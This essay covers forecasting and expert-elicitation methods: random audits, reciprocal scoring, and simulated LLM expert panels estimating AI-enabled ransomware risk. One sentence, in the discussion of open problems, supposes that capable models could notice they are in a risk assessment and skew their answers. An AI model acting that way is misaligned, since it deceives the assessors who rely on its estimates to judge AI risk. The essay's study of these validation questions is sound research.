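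Because forecasters don't know which papers the reviewer will judge, they have a reason to work on all of them. Random selection also preserves the incentives of a proper scoring rule. Let a be the chance that the reviewer judges a given paper, q the forecaster's real belief about the probability of approval, and p the reported probability. If a does not depend on the forecast or the verdict, the expected Brier score is

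Expected penalty = a × [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

This is the usual formula multiplied by a constant, so the penalty is still lowest when p = q. The same argument works for any proper score. A small audit probability a weakens the incentive to work carefully, but the organisers can offset this by dividing each penalty by a. If they audit a tenth of the papers, they multiply each audited paper's penalty by ten. They can give important papers a higher chance of an audit, as long as they set that chance before they see any forecasts.

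Hand-picking the papers breaks these incentives. Suppose the reviewer judges every paper with a forecast between 20 and 80 percent, because those look unsettled, but only a tenth of the rest. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70 percent has an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70 percent. Reporting 85 percent lowers the expected penalty to 0.1 × (0.15² + 0.21), or about 0.02, because the reviewer will probably not judge the paper.

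The reviewer's taste can also distort the forecasts. Suppose the reviewer is three times as likely to pick a paper that deserves approval as one that doesn't. The report with the lowest expected penalty is then

p = 3q ÷ (3q + 1 − q)

For a paper with a 40 percent chance of approval, the formula gives 67 percent. The problem would not show up in the scores, because about 67 percent of the papers like this that the reviewer picks do get approval. But the forecasts for the unread papers would be far too high.

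A language model that receives no reward for its score has no incentive to exaggerate, but the organisers still need a random sample to find out how accurate it is on the papers nobody has judged.

### A trial with historical claims

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* (2019) describes a small trial of this design with human forecasters. The evaluator, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, was a researcher known for checking the factual claims in books. She chose ten claims from a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes making an initial estimate of each claim's accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, and she investigated eight of the claims, chosen at random.

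The best forecasts came from 19 people whom the organisers recruited through forecasting platforms and at events linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Their combined predictions scored about as well as giving a 70 percent probability to something that then happens. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates and the predictions of paid online workers did much worse. Van Nostrand's score was roughly equivalent to giving such an event 5 percent. But the online workers had less time and did not know whose conclusions they were predicting.

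A combined forecast cost about 20 percent more than asking Van Nostrand to research the claim, counting the value of the forecasters' time. The organisers estimate that money spent on forecasters produced about 72 percent as much information as the same amount spent on her. The design saves expert time when the evaluator checks only a small fraction of the claims. Van Nostrand checked eight out of ten, so the trial didn't test the design under those conditions.

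Her initial estimates were also a weak baseline, because they were overconfident. The organisers suspect that much of the improvement may have come from widening the ranges. If so, her initial estimates with wider ranges might have done nearly as well. Before deciding, she also read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their opinions removed, and this could have drawn her towards their conclusions. In two smaller, earlier trials, the combined forecasts predicted her evaluations poorly.

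A commenter on the report also objected that forecasters who think the evaluator is biased gain nothing by saying so, because they are rewarded for predicting the evaluator's verdict. To address this, the organisers propose asking forecasters for their own view as well as their prediction of the evaluator's. A forecaster who predicts the evaluator accurately but still disagrees may know something the evaluator doesn't.

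### Using quick answers to predict careful ones

Experts' quick reactions might help predict their considered judgments at a much lower cost. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea, mostly with volunteers rather than experts. In one task, participants judged numerical claims, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, could revise it during the next minute, and then had three more minutes. In another task, they judged politicians' statements, with up to eight minutes in total and access to a search engine. The goal was to predict each person's final probability, even if it was wrong.

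The team collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people and tried several algorithms, including the kind that recommends films based on similar viewers' ratings. They concluded that the dataset was unsuitable. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than the team had expected, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The typical participant answered only about five questions per task, which left little data about each person.

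Newer language models remove one of the obstacles because they can read a question and reason about it. Answers clearly varied from question to question, but the algorithms of 2018 could barely use this. The other obstacles remain. If extra time hardly changes an expert's answer, a quick answer is already enough. If experts differ mainly because of noise, no system can predict most of the differences. A better dataset would contain many answers from each expert, some of them repeated, on questions where research often changes people's minds.

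### Scoring forecasters against each other

These methods need someone whose verdict serves as the standard. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that doesn't. It divides forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and rewards each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If the forecasters expect one another to look for the truth, each does best by looking for it too.

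The incentive can also reward lazy answers. Asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, three forecasters could all say zero and win the full prize without doing any work. Karger and colleagues show that such answers stop being stable if all participants know that at least one of them always works hard, and expect anyone who works hard to reach the same answer.

Forecasters may also ignore evidence that they think the other group lacks. Karger and colleagues respond that a large group will probably find it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. The argument is weaker for specialist knowledge. If each person's chance is 1 percent, the chance that all 50 miss the evidence is 61 percent.

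In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities almost four weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. Seventeen superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered the same questions. The table shows each group's median error on a standardised scale, where lower is better.

| Participants and incentive | Error of central estimate | Error across the full range |
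|---|---|---|
| Online participants, prizes by lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Online participants, prizes for matching real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Online participants, prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, prizes for matching real outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For central estimates, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as scoring against real outcomes. Across the full range of each forecast, it improved on the lottery group by about two thirds as much as outcome scoring did. But the superforecasters were competing for accuracy, so the forecasts that the other participants were predicting were still tied to real outcomes. When a question has no outcome, each group can only try to predict the other's forecasts.

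Another study by the same team came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen top forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US Covid-19 deaths under eleven policies and two packages of policies. The question specified that each policy would take effect immediately, because otherwise a forecaster might predict more deaths with a mask mandate on the grounds that governments tend to impose mandates when deaths are high. The forecasters converged on recommendations that Karger and colleagues consider sound even in hindsight. Their convergence is weak evidence, because the scoring rewarded it.

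Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose using the method for long-range catastrophic risks, where a shared mistake could go unnoticed for decades. Suppose the true value is θ, everyone's information is off by the same amount b, and e and u are the remaining errors of one forecaster and of the other group's median:

Distance from the other group = (θ + b + e) − (θ + b + u) = e − u

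Distance from the truth = b + e

An error that all the forecasters share cancels out of the score, so a forecaster who notices it loses money by correcting it. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters give weight α to the truth and weight π to the prize. Someone who knew about the shared error would still do best to include a fraction π/(α + π) of it in the forecast, so a larger prize would make forecasters less honest. Karger and colleagues assume in the model that everyone's information is unbiased, and in practice they rely on recruiting people with good records. Those records come from questions that had outcomes, so they may not rule out a shared bias on questions that don't.

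The problem would probably be worse with AI systems, because even models from different companies share many errors.

### Human and simulated panels on ransomware

Researchers who model AI risks depend heavily on expert judgments that no outcome can check. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected yearly damage from a type of cyberattack by multiplying four factors:

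Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the team used a Delphi process, in which experts estimate, see each other's reasons and estimate again. The team invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. It split the four factors into ten quantities, each to be estimated at five levels of AI ability, so a full set was 50 estimates per specialist.

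The team then put the questions to five personas running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with a different security background. The personas answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials. The simulation therefore left out the exchange of views that is central to a Delphi process.

The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70 percent. These gaps compound when the model multiplies the factors. If three quantities were each 70 percent lower, the total would be 37 times smaller. In the actual comparison, some human estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times as large as the simulated ones.

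The personas also disagreed with each other less than the specialists did, as simulated respondents usually do. A clearer fault was that the total risk implied by their estimates sometimes fell as the benchmark tasks got harder. The prompt said that the AI could solve the named task and all the easier ones, so naming a harder task should never reduce the risk. A researcher can detect this kind of inconsistency without knowing the true risk.

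The human panel's estimate of total risk rose steadily, but the specialists saw all the tasks together, which made consistency easier. They also made mistakes. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another gave the same answer for every task.

Murray and colleagues also used simulated experts for eight other types of attack, for which they had no human panel to compare against. One specialist reviewed the results for implausible values. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

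### A simulated Delphi process

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, also simulated the exchange of views. Five personas receive the evidence and give estimates with reasons. A mediator, also a language model, summarises the estimates and main arguments anonymously, and the personas then revise their answers. GPT-5.1 answered the ransomware questions in about 11 minutes for $11.

Since the true answers are unknown, Lorenz and Fritz tested conditions that any reliable estimator should meet. One condition is accuracy on similar questions with known answers. They hid an AI system's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the personas to estimate it from the results of other systems. Across three benchmarks, the estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the real rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to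 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems.

A reliable estimator should also respond to evidence. Hiding the names of the systems and benchmarks lowered the correlations within each type of task to 0.30 or less. Memory doesn't seem to explain the results, because on the one benchmark old enough to be in the training data, the models made errors roughly three to four times as large when they had to recall the rates without seeing the other results.

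These tests are only weak evidence about the risk estimates, because placing a familiar AI system in a table of similar systems is much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware. The personas also answered the test questions in a single round, so the results don't show whether simulated discussion improves accuracy.

Lorenz and Fritz also compared their panels with human experts. In an earlier study of malware development, two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of these panels by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8 points. On ransomware, the simulated panels generally matched the human estimates of probabilities but not of quantities. The table gives median estimates for the most capable AI that the panels considered.

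| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Yearly attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the medians gives about 12,000 attempted attacks a year for the human panel, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.5's estimates had tended to be lower than those of the same experts, so a correction for one model could move another's estimates further from the experts'.

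Another disagreement came from the wording of a question about ransom payments. According to the briefing, 30 percent of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. In each simulated panel, four of the five personas started from $165,000, which is 30 percent of $550,000 and the average across all victims, including those who pay nothing. The question was meant to be about victims who pay, but its wording allowed both readings.

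One Opus persona read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary showed that this estimate was unusually high, the persona lowered it to $275,000, so the discussion moved the panel further from the intended answer. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6 percent of $550,000.

The researchers found the ambiguity because the simulated and human answers differed. If the people and the personas had misread the question in the same way, their agreement would have looked like a success. Checking only the disagreements can therefore make a simulation look more reliable than it is.

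### Why agreement does not establish truth

A simulated expert's error has two parts:

Simulated estimate − truth = (simulated estimate − expert's estimate) + (expert's estimate − truth)

Comparing the simulation with the expert measures only how well the simulation imitates the expert. The expert's own error remains unknown, and it can be large even when the imitation is perfect.

Agreement between an expert and the AI would be some evidence that their answer is right if they had reached it independently. Suppose each is right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 69 percent of the time (0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16)). If the AI has only learned to repeat what experts say, including their mistakes, its agreement adds no evidence, and the figure stays at 60 percent however often they agree. Language models learn from the reports and papers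 that experts write, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent of the experts' errors.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports related doubts from a workshop with 22 specialists. Some worried that simulated experts lack empirical validation, while others were keen to test them because few people know enough about both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Human panels are also an uncertain standard, since they often disagree with each other.

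Jackson and colleagues also point out that using AI to estimate the danger from AI is circular. More capable models might recognise that they are taking part in a risk assessment and bias their answers. Policymakers may distrust automated estimates even when the estimates are as accurate as human ones. The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with past events, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them.

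One partial solution is to build several risk models and see where they agree. Two models may give very different figures for total damage but rank the same safeguard as most useful. That agreement would help a government set priorities, although models built on the same expert opinions could still all be wrong in the same way.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing parts of a risk model in randomised trials. For instance, researchers could give only some novice hackers access to an AI system and compare how many in each group complete a particular step of an attack. The result would directly check both the human and the simulated estimates for that step. Such a trial can't measure how many criminals would attempt ransomware or how often they would attack, the quantities on which the simulated panels differed most.
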